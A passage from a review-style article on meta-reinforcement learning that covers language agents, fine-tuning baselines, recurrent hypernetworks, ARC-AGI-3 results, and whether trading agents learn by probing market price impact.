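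According to Norman and Clune, AdA adapts to complex new tasks in a way that resembles human learning. Hoppmann and Scholz discuss two techniques that helped it scale: distillation and an automated curriculum. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate a trained one. The curriculum selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at its current stage. A curriculum may also ease the credit problem, because an agent can learn to use information it finds by chance on easy tasks before it faces tasks where it has to search.

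AdA's developers noted, however, that the agent always maximized its reward in the current episode, not the total over all episodes. Norman and Clune take this as a sign that AdA might struggle when it has to sacrifice reward early on. AdA is thus good evidence that agents can learn to experiment in rich environments when this means giving up little reward, but not that they will sacrifice more to gain information. The production rules also stay the same from one episode to the next, so AdA never has to discover that a rule has stopped working.

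### Language agents

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment by writing commands and reading the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually trains it to succeed in a single attempt, so a failed attempt that revealed something useful gets no credit. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., December 2025) introduced LaMer, which trains the model over up to three attempts at the same task.

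After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The next attempt begins from the same starting state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the model's context. The weights change during training but not during use. For an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m > n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)} ,$$

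where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later one, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is normally 0.6. If the first attempt fails and the second earns 1, the actions in the first attempt receive a credit of 0.6. If only the third succeeds, they receive 0.36. Training also rewards the reflection for the result of the attempt that follows it.

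Jiang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, MineSweeper requires finding hidden mines, and WebShop simulates an online shop. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. LaMer also uses GiGPO as its training algorithm. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

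| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer gains much more from extra attempts than GiGPO does, but it does worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop. A user who needs the task done right the first time would be better off with GiGPO in those two environments.

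For every task, LaMer generated eight groups of three consecutive attempts, and GiGPO generated 24 separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a matched training budget, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because each attempt in a group has to wait for the previous one to finish, and later attempts have more text to process. GiGPO might have narrowed the gap if it had trained for as long as LaMer.

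It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from experimentation. In Sokoban, the whole board is visible, so a failed attempt can't reveal a hidden fact, and the agent can only learn from its planning mistakes. MineSweeper is a better test, because stepping on a mine shows where it is, and restarting from the same state should leave it there. Fittingly, the largest gain came in MineSweeper, and so did the best results from a higher $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ of 0.9, which gives early attempts more credit for later success.

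Reflections matter more in some tasks than in others. When the context contained only the earlier attempts, the success rate after three attempts was 34.8% in Sokoban, lower than GiGPO's, but 89.3% in WebShop, the same as when reflections were included. When it contained only the reflections, the success rate was slightly higher than with both in Sokoban and clearly higher in MineSweeper, at 80.5%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short summary guides the model better than a long record.

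In a text-based household simulator, LaMer also did better than ordinary training on two kinds of task that neither agent had trained on. It succeeded 81.0% of the time on tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and 50.2% of the time on tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0%. The rules of each task stayed the same between attempts, so a reflection that was correct after the first attempt was still correct in the third, and the model never had to learn when to disregard its earlier reflections.

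## Does meta-reinforcement learning beat simpler methods, and what happens when a change is unfamiliar?

Papers that introduce a new meta-reinforcement learning method mostly compare it with older meta-reinforcement learning methods. Engineers deciding whether to use one need to know how it compares with simpler methods given the same data. Which does better depends largely on how long the agent has to adapt and how closely the new conditions resemble those in training.

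### Fine-tuning a policy trained on many tasks

A simpler alternative is to train a single policy on many tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, then continue training it on the new task. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) compared this approach with Reptile, PEARL and RL² in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. Their three benchmarks were the platform game Coinrun, a simulated robot arm and Atari video games, and agents saw only images in each.

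| Benchmark | Training tasks | New tasks | Adaptation budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun | Up to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | 2 million steps | Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, RL² did not improve |
| Robot arm | 10 tasks | 1 task, in five different splits | About 9 hours on four graphics cards | Fine-tuning and Reptile did equally well, PEARL did not improve |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | 100,000 steps | No method reliably beat training from scratch, PEARL did not improve |

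In the two game benchmarks, every method had the same number of training steps and the same number of adaptation steps. RL² learned its 10,000 Coinrun training levels about as well as the multi-task policy, with an average reward of 7.8 compared with 7.5, and failed only when it had to adapt to new levels.

However, these benchmarks leave out the problem that memory-based methods are meant to solve. Mandi and colleagues assumed that an agent can always recognize its task from a single image, as a player can tell Pong from Breakout at a glance. PEARL's encoder therefore did not have to learn to infer a task from experience, and the researchers attribute its failure with the robot arm to this. When they let PEARL change its weights on three of the new Atari games, it did about as well as the fine-tuned policy.

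Fine-tuning also had plenty of time to adapt. In the MoSS experiments, a robot's target lasted 200 steps on average, which is too short for 100,000 steps of adaptation. Time also mattered in the RoboSumo experiments, where tracking became competitive once it had more than about 50 episodes per round. Fine-tuning is thus a strong choice for a new task that is easy to recognize and lasts a long time, but Mandi and colleagues did not test it on short, hidden changes.

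### Do agents with memory need special machinery?

RL² trains a recurrent network on rewards alone, while methods such as VariBAD add an encoder with its own training goal. Both train agents on many tasks, so choosing between them decides how to design a meta-reinforcement learning agent, not whether to use one.

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argue that plain recurrent networks did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had implemented them badly. Their own version matched or beat specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. Two design choices mattered a great deal. The first was to give separate memories to the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates their value. An agent with a shared memory failed to learn even simple tasks. The second was the training algorithm. Replacing one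 standard algorithm with another raised the score of a four-legged robot with hidden velocities from 311 to 2,124.

Only six of the 21 environments were meta-reinforcement learning problems. The recurrent network matched or beat VariBAD in four of them. It did worse in the other two, where a four-legged robot and a humanoid had to find out which direction to run.

Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, considered this evidence inconclusive. They objected that Ni and colleagues had tuned their network on each benchmark but taken the other methods' results or settings from the original papers. The comparison also included only one specialized meta-reinforcement learning method. In their own experiments, Beck, Xiong and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget, with five learning rates and three training runs for each.

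Under these conditions, the plain recurrent network performed poorly on the simulated walking robots, and a recurrent hypernetwork did much better. An ordinary recurrent agent feeds its memory into a policy network whose weights are fixed after training, whereas a hypernetwork uses the memory to set all the policy network's weights. This lets the agent behave in completely different ways in different tasks.

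The recurrent hypernetwork earned the highest returns on all three grid problems. It was well ahead on two of the four robot problems and slightly ahead on a third. On the fourth, where 65 physical properties varied, a method trained to predict those properties ended with slightly higher returns. When the researchers also trained the hypernetwork to identify the task in one of the grid problems, its return fell.

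With only three runs per method, small differences in these results mean little. Still, both papers found that an agent can learn to adapt from rewards alone if its network is well designed. Neither paper changed the task during a trial, so the results do not show whether the extra parts of methods such as TRIO and FANS-RL help when the rules change.

### One robust policy for all conditions

Engineers can also train a policy without memory to cope with a wide range of conditions. Ni and colleagues compared their recurrent network with MRPO, a method of this kind that aims to perform well in the worst cases. Three simulated robots had to run while their density and friction varied between episodes. The researchers tested each agent under 100 conditions and also averaged its results over the worst ten.

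The recurrent network matched or beat MRPO on all three robots, even under the worst conditions, although it was trained only to do well on average. An agent with memory can work out during an episode how slippery the ground is, while a robust policy has to use one compromise for all conditions.

The network needed fewer simulated steps than MRPO but much more computation for each one. A million steps took the network 7 hours and MRPO 0.4 hours. If simulated data is plentiful, an engineer could train MRPO on about 17 times as much of it in the same time. Ni and colleagues did not test how well MRPO would do with that much data.

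Tuning may also explain part of the difference. The recurrent network beat an "oracle" policy that received the hidden properties as an input, which should not happen if both are equally well trained. Ni and colleagues think the oracle did worse because they had chosen its settings to suit the recurrent network.

### New values of familiar properties

In a mild form of unfamiliar change, the same properties vary as in training, but their values fall outside the training range. Ni and colleagues tested this with two robots whose density, friction and motor power varied. The table shows the share of successful episodes.

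| Robot | Values within the training range | Values outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 99% | 66% |
| One-legged hopper | 76% | 30% |

On values outside the training range, the recurrent network's success fell by about a third with the half-cheetah and by more than half with the hopper. With the hopper, EPOpt, another robust method, matched the network approximately on familiar values but did worse on unfamiliar ones, so memory did help with unfamiliar values.

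A longer memory does not always help in such cases. When the researchers shortened the hopper's training sequences from 64 steps to 5, its success rate outside the training range rose from 29% to 42%. Longer sequences may give a network more chances to learn patterns that hold only in training.

### Faster or slower change than in training

An agent may also know every regime but be wrong about how long each one lasts. For example, suppose two agents face the switching arms, which give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. One agent has learned to expect a swap every 20 pulls on average, and the other every 1,000. Both otherwise use Bayes' rule correctly. The table gives the approximate share of pulls on the wrong arm, with the average reward per pull in brackets.

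| What the agent expects | Swaps every 20 pulls | Swaps every 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| A swap every 20 pulls | 16% (0.70) | 6% (0.76) |
| A swap every 1,000 pulls | 23% (0.66) | 1% (0.79) |

When swaps are frequent, the agent that expects few of them reacts too slowly, taking about eight pulls to notice a swap, compared with three for the other agent. When swaps are rare, the agent that expects many of them keeps leaving the good arm after ordinary bad luck. But even when the expected rate is wrong by a factor of 50, the agent loses only 0.03 or 0.04 per pull, and it still earns much more than the 0.5 of a frozen policy.

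These figures are for ideal agents. Trained networks can do worse because nothing ensures that they behave sensibly at speeds they weren't trained on. Chen and colleagues' transformer lost its advantage on cycles shorter than those in training, but Genewein and colleagues' networks did no worse than an ideal agent with the same wrong expectation.

### New kinds of task

*METTA*, from October 2026, reports unusually good results on new kinds of tasks. Its tests include the Meta-World robot-arm benchmark. In the ML10 and ML45 versions, agents train on 10 or 45 families of tasks and are then tested on new families.

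The METTA agent has two kinds of memory. The memory it uses within an episode is itself a small neural network, $f_{\mathcal{M}}$. At each step, the agent turns its latest experience into two lists of numbers, $k_t$ and $v_t$, and adjusts the memory so that it predicts the second from the first:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t\, \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac{1}{2} \big\lVert f_{\mathcal{M}_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \big\rVert^2 .$$

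The memory can learn from every step, even if the agent has not yet earned any reward, whereas MAML's update requires several episodes of rewards. The outer loop trains the memory's starting weights and the rules that produce $k_t$ and $v_t$. At the end of each episode, the agent stores a summary and resets this memory. In later episodes, it can look up the summaries that seem most relevant.

The agent succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on the new families, beating the other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. Those methods included RL², MAML, PEARL, VariBAD and three transformer-based methods. Every method had the same amount of interaction and five training runs. In each test, the agent had 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, or at most 12,500 steps, far fewer than the fine-tuned policies of Mandi and colleagues used.

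Much of this success came from the summaries of earlier episodes. Without them, the success rate on new ML10 families stayed at around 30%. Memory updates within an episode made little difference on these families.

The competing methods ran with the default settings from their own software, so Beck, Xiong and colleagues' objection to unequal tuning may apply here too. The comparison also omits fine-tuning after multi-task training, the baseline that Mandi and colleagues had recommended for this kind of test.

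The task family stays the same throughout each trial, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the agent can cope with a change during use. The design may even make such changes harder to handle, because the agent stores its summaries as an unordered set, with no record of which is the most recent. If the task changed after ten episodes, the agent could favour summaries that resembled its current experience, but it could not favour the newer ones for being recent. *METTA* suggests adding information about time or recency as future work on changing environments.

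A robot's body can also be new. In *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified body to train the part of the agent that recognizes the task, then reuse that part on several walking robots. Each robot still has to learn its own low-level controller. The whole process took 38 million interactions for four robots, compared with 160 million for MELTS, an earlier method that learns both parts together. This reduction depends on the new robots having the same kinds of task as the simplified one, such as reaching a certain speed.

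### An applied case: batteries in buildings

In *Meta-RL with Shared Representations Enables Fast Adaptation in Energy Systems*, Zangato, Osmani and Alizadeh (2026) used consumption records from real buildings to train agents that control batteries. At each step, the agent decides how much to charge or discharge a building's battery to reduce the electricity bill and avoid sudden jumps in demand. The researchers grouped the buildings by consumption pattern and tested the agents on buildings not used in training.

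Their method builds on Reptile. It meta-trains the part of the network that interprets the building's state and the part that estimates future rewards. The part that chooses actions starts from random weights in each new building. The table shows how many steps an agent needed to reach the same average reward.

| Starting point | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Meta-trained | About 70,000 |
| Trained on one other building | About 250,000 |
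| Random weights | About 400,000 |

The meta-trained agent's yearly electricity cost was 14% lower than a simple rule-based controller's. Plain Reptile's was 13% lower, so the additions to Reptile made little difference to the final bill. The other four agents, including RL², had costs ranging from 5% below the rule-based controller's to 2% above it.

The weakest part of the comparison is the pretrained policy, which had trained on only one type of building. A policy trained on many buildings and then fine-tuned would have been a stronger baseline. Meta-training took about 180 million steps (600 batches of three tasks, with 100,000 steps per task). The meta-trained agent would have to be used in about 550 buildings to save that many steps compared with starting from random weights, or about 1,000 buildings compared with starting from the pretrained policy.

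At one decision per hour, the 70,000 steps would take eight years, so even this "fast" adaptation has to happen in a simulator. The agents also did not have to infer a hidden change, because they could observe the weather and prices that distinguished one week from another.

On the researchers' own larger set of 1,529 buildings, meta-training helped a lot when the new buildings resembled the training group. When the buildings were less similar, the agent still did reasonably well but needed more steps. In the two least similar groups, it did worse than an agent that started from random weights. A learned starting point can therefore be harmful if the new environment is different enough, so engineers would do well to measure that difference before relying on one.

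This study used real consumption data but simulated batteries. Nagabandi and colleagues' six-legged robot remains better evidence of adaptation on physical equipment. After losing a leg, it followed its path more accurately with their method than with rival methods.

### General-purpose models as a rival

General-purpose language models may make specialized meta-training unnecessary for some problems. After training on vast, varied data, they can adapt to a new task using the text in their context, without changing their weights. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

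Scores have risen quickly since then, but they depend on how much a model can remember between actions.

| Model | What it keeps between actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning is discarded | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its internal reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the two GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a November 2026 score of 100% for the later GPT-6.2. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 percentage points just from keeping its reasoning, which suggests that memory was a large part of what it lacked on the standard setup.

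The games require exploration, and the best models now explore efficiently. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. According to ARC Prize, it turned its observations into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them.

Still, better exploration may not explain all of the improvement since March. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five of the games, which keep most of the logic but remove the need to interpret a picture. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cleared every level of all five, so some of the low early scores probably reflected trouble with images and spatial reasoning. The text versions do not match the originals exactly, because some puzzles are inherently spatial.

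Simple search also competed well at first. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) presents a program that maps the states it has visited and tries visually promising actions first. On the preview games, it did much better than the best language models of the time. A program can thus make progress by searching systematically without working out the rules, although the benchmark's scoring favours players who need few actions.

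None of these results compares a language model with a meta-trained agent on the same task. The two also suit different uses. Running GPT-6 Astra through the test on the standard setup cost $26,000. The METTA agent takes about two milliseconds per step on a single graphics card, which is fast enough to control a robot.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also not evidence that a model can detect a change in rules it has already learned. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the benchmark is meant to require exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment, but does not list detecting such a change. Even if some games alter their rules midway, the published totals combine all the games, so they would not show how well a model handled those changes. A direct test would let a model master a game, reverse one of the controls without warning, and count the actions the model takes to recover.

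## What can an agent learn by experimenting in a market?

Financial markets often change without warning. *Portfolio Reinforcement Learning with Scenario-Context Rollout* (Bendatu and Lu, 2026) points out that expected returns, volatility and the links between assets all shift with the economy. A profitable strategy also tends to lose its edge because other traders look for the same opportunities, an effect known as alpha decay. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2008 estimate that a short-term strategy takes three to seven months to develop and then works for only three to four months.

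An agent that adapts by itself would be useful under these conditions. Van Oort and colleagues argue that meta-reinforcement learning also suits markets because its agents can "actively investigate the state of their environment". They cite Dasgupta and colleagues, whose agents experimented on small causal systems at no cost. Experiments in a market usually cost money, and a trader can learn a lot for free by watching prices. An experiment is therefore worth paying for only if it reveals something the trader couldn't learn by watching.

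### What watching cannot reveal

Most stock exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. A limit order has a set price and stays in the book until someone accepts it, which may never happen. A market order trades immediately with the best offers in the book. If it is large, it uses up the best offers and continues with worse ones, and other traders may change their prices in response. The resulting price movement against the trader is called price impact.

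| What the agent wants to know | How it can find out |
|---|---|
| How volatile a stock is | Watch prices |
| Whether two stocks tend to fall together | Watch prices |
| Whether its limit order will fill | Place the order |
| How far its order moves the price | Trade |
| How others respond to its order | Trade, then watch |

Park and Van Roy (2012), in *Adaptive Execution*, build this distinction into a model of price changes. Leaving out the fading effects of trades, it is

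$$\Delta p_t = g^\top f_{t-1} + \lambda u_t + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $f$ contains observable factors such as inflation or past returns, $u_t$ is the number of shares the agent buys, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The agent can estimate $g$ by watching how prices follow the factors. But if it never trades, $u_t$ is always zero and the data contain no information about its price impact, $\lambda$.

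Records of other people's trades are only a partial substitute for experimenting. Prices tend to rise after large purchases, but people often buy because they have reason to expect a rise, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Public data also do not identify who sent each order, so an outsider cannot tell which trades were parts of one large purchase. An agent that trades at times unrelated to any news can measure its own effect on prices without these problems.

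### The cost of a probing order

Suppose an agent receives a signal that a stock will rise by 12 cents by the end of the day, when the agent will sell. If it buys $x$ thousand shares, it pays an extra $\lambda x$ cents for each of them, and this impact fades before it sells. Its profit in thousands of cents is

$$x\,(12 - \lambda x),$$

which is highest when $x = 6/\lambda$. The agent knows only that $\lambda$ is either 1 or 3, with equal probability.

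| $\lambda$ | Best order | Profit from the best order | Profit from 3,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 shares | $360 | $270 |
| 3 | 2,000 shares | $120 | $90 |
| Average | | $240 | $180 |

Without knowing $\lambda$, the agent earns the most on average, $180, by buying 3,000 shares. Knowing $\lambda$ would raise its average profit to $240, so the knowledge is worth $60 for this trade.

To learn $\lambda$, the agent can buy 1,000 shares the day before, when it expects no rise, and sell them that evening. This probe loses $10 if $\lambda$ is 1 and $30 if $\lambda$ is 3, or $20 on average. If little else moves the price, the agent can tell whether it moved by 1 cent or by 3, and the probe is worth $40 more than it costs. However, the benefit lasts for only one trade, because the agent's first ordinary order of 3,000 shares would have moved the price by 3 or 9 cents and revealed $\lambda$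 anyway.

Noise can make the probe too expensive. If the price fluctuates ten times as much for other reasons, the probe has to be ten times as large to be equally reliable. It then costs 100 times as much, or $2,000, because the agent pays ten times the impact on ten times as many shares. Splitting it into smaller probes does not help, because 100 probes of 1,000 shares give the same information as one of 10,000 and cost the same in total. In such a market, the agent also takes longer to learn $\lambda$ from ordinary orders, so learning it early is worth more than $60, but still much less than $2,000.

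The answer can also expire. Suppose that, with probability $q$, the market redraws $\lambda$ between the probe and the main order. Knowing the old value is then worth

$$\frac{720}{(1+q)(3-q)} - 180$$

dollars. This is $60 when $q = 0$ and falls below the $20 cost of the probe when $q$ is above about 37%.

Park and Van Roy note that learning about price impact takes less deliberate exploration than many other problems, because a trader's normal activity provides evidence. Extra exploration still helped significantly in their simulations. One reason is that a trader who overestimates price impact trades less, and so gathers less evidence that the estimate is wrong.

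In the example, an agent convinced that $\lambda = 3$ buys only 2,000 shares at each signal. If $\lambda$ is actually 1, it earns $200 each time when it could earn $360. Each order moves the price by 2 cents, not the 6 the agent expects. If the price also fluctuates by about 6 cents for other reasons, the agent needs about nine orders before the 4-cent difference stands out clearly from the noise. With orders of 6,000 shares, the difference would be 12 cents, and one order would give equally strong evidence.

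Their method, CTRACE, reduces this problem by pulling its estimates of price impact towards zero, which encourages trading, and by revising them only when it has enough evidence and some time has passed since the last revision. In simulations, it did better than a method that always acts on its latest estimate, and much better than a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for efficient exploration. Park and Van Roy also prove that CTRACE's regret grows only with the square of the logarithm of time. The proof assumes that price impact is fixed, although they acknowledge that traders have to re-estimate it as trading venues and other participants change.

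### Why replayed prices cannot teach this

The simplest way to train a trading agent is to replay historical prices. The agent chooses a trade, and the program looks up the next recorded price and calculates the profit. Bendatu and Lu explain that the record contains only one continuation from each moment, so the agent cannot test what would have happened if it had acted differently.

In the example above, a simple replay would set $\lambda$ to zero. Every share would appear to earn 12 cents, so the agent would learn to buy as many as it could. Designers therefore usually subtract a trading cost that increases with the amount the agent trades, as in Bendatu and Lu's model. The agent can learn to allow for the cost formula, but it cannot discover that the formula is wrong for the current market.

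Meta-training on such data may even teach an agent not to experiment. If the cost formula never changes, a probing order loses money and reveals nothing new, so the outer loop trains the agent not to place one. Designers could give the agent a reason to probe by changing the formula from trial to trial, but it would then learn to distinguish only between the formulas they had thought of.

Adding more price scenarios does not solve this problem. Bendatu and Lu generate possible next-day returns under economic shocks, which exposes their agent to more varied conditions, but the scenarios depend on the state of the market and the economy, not on what the agent buys.

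### Markets made of programmed traders

A simulator can respond to an agent if it contains other traders, but the agent can learn only about the responses that the designers have included. For instance, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) simulates competition between market makers, traders who continually offer to both buy and sell. Offers closer to the middle price are more likely to fill, so agents can learn how to price their offers against their rivals'. However, the middle price moves randomly regardless of who trades, so agents cannot learn about price impact, the effect of their own trades on the price.

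In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) train a market maker in three simulated markets. Some of the other traders act at random. "Tactical" traders respond to the current imbalance between buying and selling volume, and "strategic" traders respond to a weighted average of past imbalances. If the agent's own orders change the imbalance, they also change what these traders do next. The agent can therefore learn how they respond, but their rules stay the same.

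In *StockMARL* (Zou and Siebers, 2025), agents learn in a simulated market alongside programmed day traders, momentum traders and cautious investors. Zou and Siebers report that the agents have advantages over models trained on historical prices, and attribute these advantages to the agents observing a variety of traders. The result is therefore not evidence that the agents benefited from experimenting.

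A learning agent can also change the market it is learning about. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (Dicks, Paskaramoorthy and Gebbie, 2022) puts a single learning agent into a simulated market and examines how it affects price-impact curves and other statistical properties.

### A meta-trained trader on 16 exchanges

Van Oort and colleagues built a much more detailed simulator, modelled on the US stock market in early 2021. It has 16 exchanges in four New Jersey data centres, with realistic delays for messages between them. The exchanges charge fees, accept several types of order, and forward an order if another exchange displays a better price.

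Most of the simulated traders are "zero intelligence plus" (ZIP) traders. They place orders at nearly random prices but adjust their profit margins according to which prices have led to trades. The market can therefore respond to a learning agent through its order books and the ZIP traders' adjustments. The stocks have no underlying value and there is no company news, so all price patterns come from the trading itself.

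The meta-trained trader works much like RL², with an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) as its memory. It observes its holdings and the best available prices. It trained for up to 24 hours on many independent simulator runs with different random starting conditions. Its reward was the growth of its portfolio.

The meta-trained trader starts with an average of $100 million in cash. A ZIP trader starts with about $2 million on average, mostly in shares, so the meta-trained trader has more than the 29 ZIP traders in its market combined. If it traded with much of that cash, it would almost certainly move prices, so it would have good reason to learn about price impact.

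Van Oort and colleagues evaluated the simulated markets by checking for statistical regularities found in real ones, such as large price changes being more common than a normal distribution predicts and volatile periods clustering together. They started from a well-known list of 11 regularities and left out three that would have required too much simulated data. They tested the other eight on 30 US stocks and dropped two that appeared in fewer than half of the stocks, which left six.

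The 2023 paper describes four experimental conditions, each with 30 runs of five trading days. In the fourth, the meta-trained trader replaced an arbitrage trader, which profits from price differences between exchanges. The paper and its appendices contain no results for this condition, but they appear in an earlier version of the study, a chapter of Van Oort's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Domain Knowledge in Deep Learning Systems* (2021).

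| Market | Traders | Average number of regularities (standard deviation) | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 exchanges | 30 ZIP | 4.26 (0.80) | Thesis and paper |
| 16 exchanges | 29 ZIP, 1 arbitrage | 4.10 (0.78) | Thesis and paper |
| 1 exchange | 30 ZIP | 4.03 (0.76) | Thesis and paper |
| 16 exchanges | 29 ZIP, 1 meta-trained | 3.75 (0.43) | Thesis only |

The first three averages do not differ significantly. According to Van Oort's thesis, the average with the meta-trained trader is significantly lower than each of the others. Recalculating the tests from the published figures, with 30 runs per condition, gives p-values of about 0.004, 0.04 and 0.09, so the difference from the single-exchange market is uncertain. Either way, the trader did not make the market more realistic by this measure.

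Yet the researchers write in the abstracts of both versions that combining detailed market rules with adaptive agents reproduces the regularities more accurately. The thesis results contradict this for the meta-trained trader, and the paper contains no results to support it. Even the benefit of the detailed market rules was not statistically significant. The researchers changed the trader's settings between the two versions, including its memory size and learning rate, so the 2023 trader might have performed differently.

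The results for individual regularities were mixed. Large price changes were more common than a normal distribution predicts in a greater share of runs with the meta-trained trader than in the other markets, but fewer runs showed the typical link between falling prices and later volatility. The trader also increased the number of trades and reduced their average size.

The list of regularities is an imperfect standard. In *Microstructure and Macrobehavior in the Modern U.S. Equity Market* (2026), Ratliff-Crain, a co-author of the 2023 paper, tested all 11 on 30 major US stocks and found support for only eight.

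A realistic market is not evidence that a trader in it can adapt or experiment. A trader could adapt perfectly and still make prices less realistic. The paper by Van Oort and colleagues and Van Oort's thesis both say that a learning agent should make a profit on average, but neither reports the trader's profits or a test in which market conditions change partway through. Neither examines whether any of the trader's orders served to gather information. To test for experimentation, researchers could vary price impact between runs and check whether the trader places early orders that lose money but improve its later ones.

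Even an agent that succeeds in the simulator might learn to rely on price differences that would disappear too quickly to exploit in a real market. Exchanges and data feeds sometimes briefly show different prices for the same stock. These discrepancies lasted about a thousand times as long in the simulator as in reality, which Van Oort and colleagues attribute mainly to the small number of traders.

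### When the other traders learn too

Van Oort and colleagues used only one meta-trained trader because training is unstable when several agents learn at once. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, take on this harder problem. In their simulator, several kinds of agent learn together, and price impact results from how they interact. Each round of trading works as follows:

1. An informed trader, who knows what the asset is really worth, decides how much to trade. A liquidity trader, who has to buy a fixed amount by a deadline, decides how much of it to buy now. Noise traders add random orders.
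2. The market makers observe only the total of all these orders, so they cannot tell who is buying or why.
3. Each market maker names a price. The exchange gives more business to those with more competitive prices, and all trades take place at one common price.

The simulator pauses before each round so that all agents observe the same market before any of them acts. Without the pause, an agent might see another's order too early and learn to exploit that flaw in the simulator.

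Cheridito and colleagues find that buying strategies optimized for a fixed price impact perform poorly once market makers learn to exploit predictable purchases. In the probing example, an agent that found $\lambda = 1$ would buy 6,000 shares at every signal. Market makers who noticed the pattern could raise their prices, so the agent's own trading would make its measurement outdated. If the agent always probed the day before a large order, market makers could also learn to treat the probe as a warning.

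Markets of learning agents also produce artefacts. Cheridito and colleagues checked their simulator against a classic economic model in which private information gradually enters prices. The agents matched the model only when the researchers restricted the form of their strategies. With more flexible strategies, the agents exploited each other's predictability and kept deviating from the model. Training may also never reach an equilibrium, so the researchers look for behaviour that has stopped changing much. An agent meta-trained in such a market could learn to exploit habits that its opponents picked up in training but real traders do not have.

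## Do trading studies show adaptation to new market regimes?

Van Oort and colleagues tested their meta-trained trader in a simulated market. Most trading studies instead use a backtest, which tests an agent on replayed prices. A backtest can't show whether the agent learns by experimenting. It can show that the agent adjusts when the market changes, but only if higher returns come from what the agent learns during the test period, rather than from better input data, a larger network or a period that happens to suit the strategy.

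Most studies report the return and two measures of risk. The Sharpe ratio, usually annualized, is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of returns. The maximum drawdown is the largest fall in portfolio value from an earlier peak.

Three studies provide the most useful comparisons. *Neuro-symbolic Meta Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Harini, Shroff and colleagues, 2023) trained a day-trading agent with RL². *Meta-Learning the Optimal Mixture of Strategies for Online Portfolio Selection* (Shen, Liu and Chen, 2025) trained a network to divide money among existing trading rules. *Graphs and Meta Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Manani and He, 2026), a Stanford course report, tried to separate the effect of meta-training from that of memory.

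| | Harini and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Manani and He |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | One to six unnamed stocks | Six standard datasets | 29 Dow Jones stocks |
| Test dates | Not given | Last quarter of each dataset | 2023–2025 |
| Compared with | Agent with fewer inputs | 14 trading rules, partial versions of the method | Agents without meta-training, equal weights |
| Trading cost | None mentioned | 0.05% | 0.01% |
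| Return | 0.11% per day | Final wealth 1.7 to 67 times the initial sum | 76% in total |
| Risk | Not reported | Maximum drawdown 12% to 83% | Sharpe ratio 1.45 |
| Runs | Not stated | Not stated | Three, but one for key comparisons |

### A day trader with price patterns

Harini and colleagues define a task as trading one stock for one day. Every minute, the agent receives prices and technical indicators and can buy, sell or wait. After an order, it receives nothing more until the price has moved by a set amount, such as 1%, or the day ends. It then gets its reward and can trade again. In principle, the agent could learn from its first few orders that a usually reliable pattern is failing that day.

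The researchers trained on 5, 10 or 15 days and tested on the next day, so the agent never trained on later prices. They did this with one, three and six stocks, which gave nine combinations. The RL² agent did better than the comparison agent in all nine, with an average daily return of 0.11% versus −0.31%.

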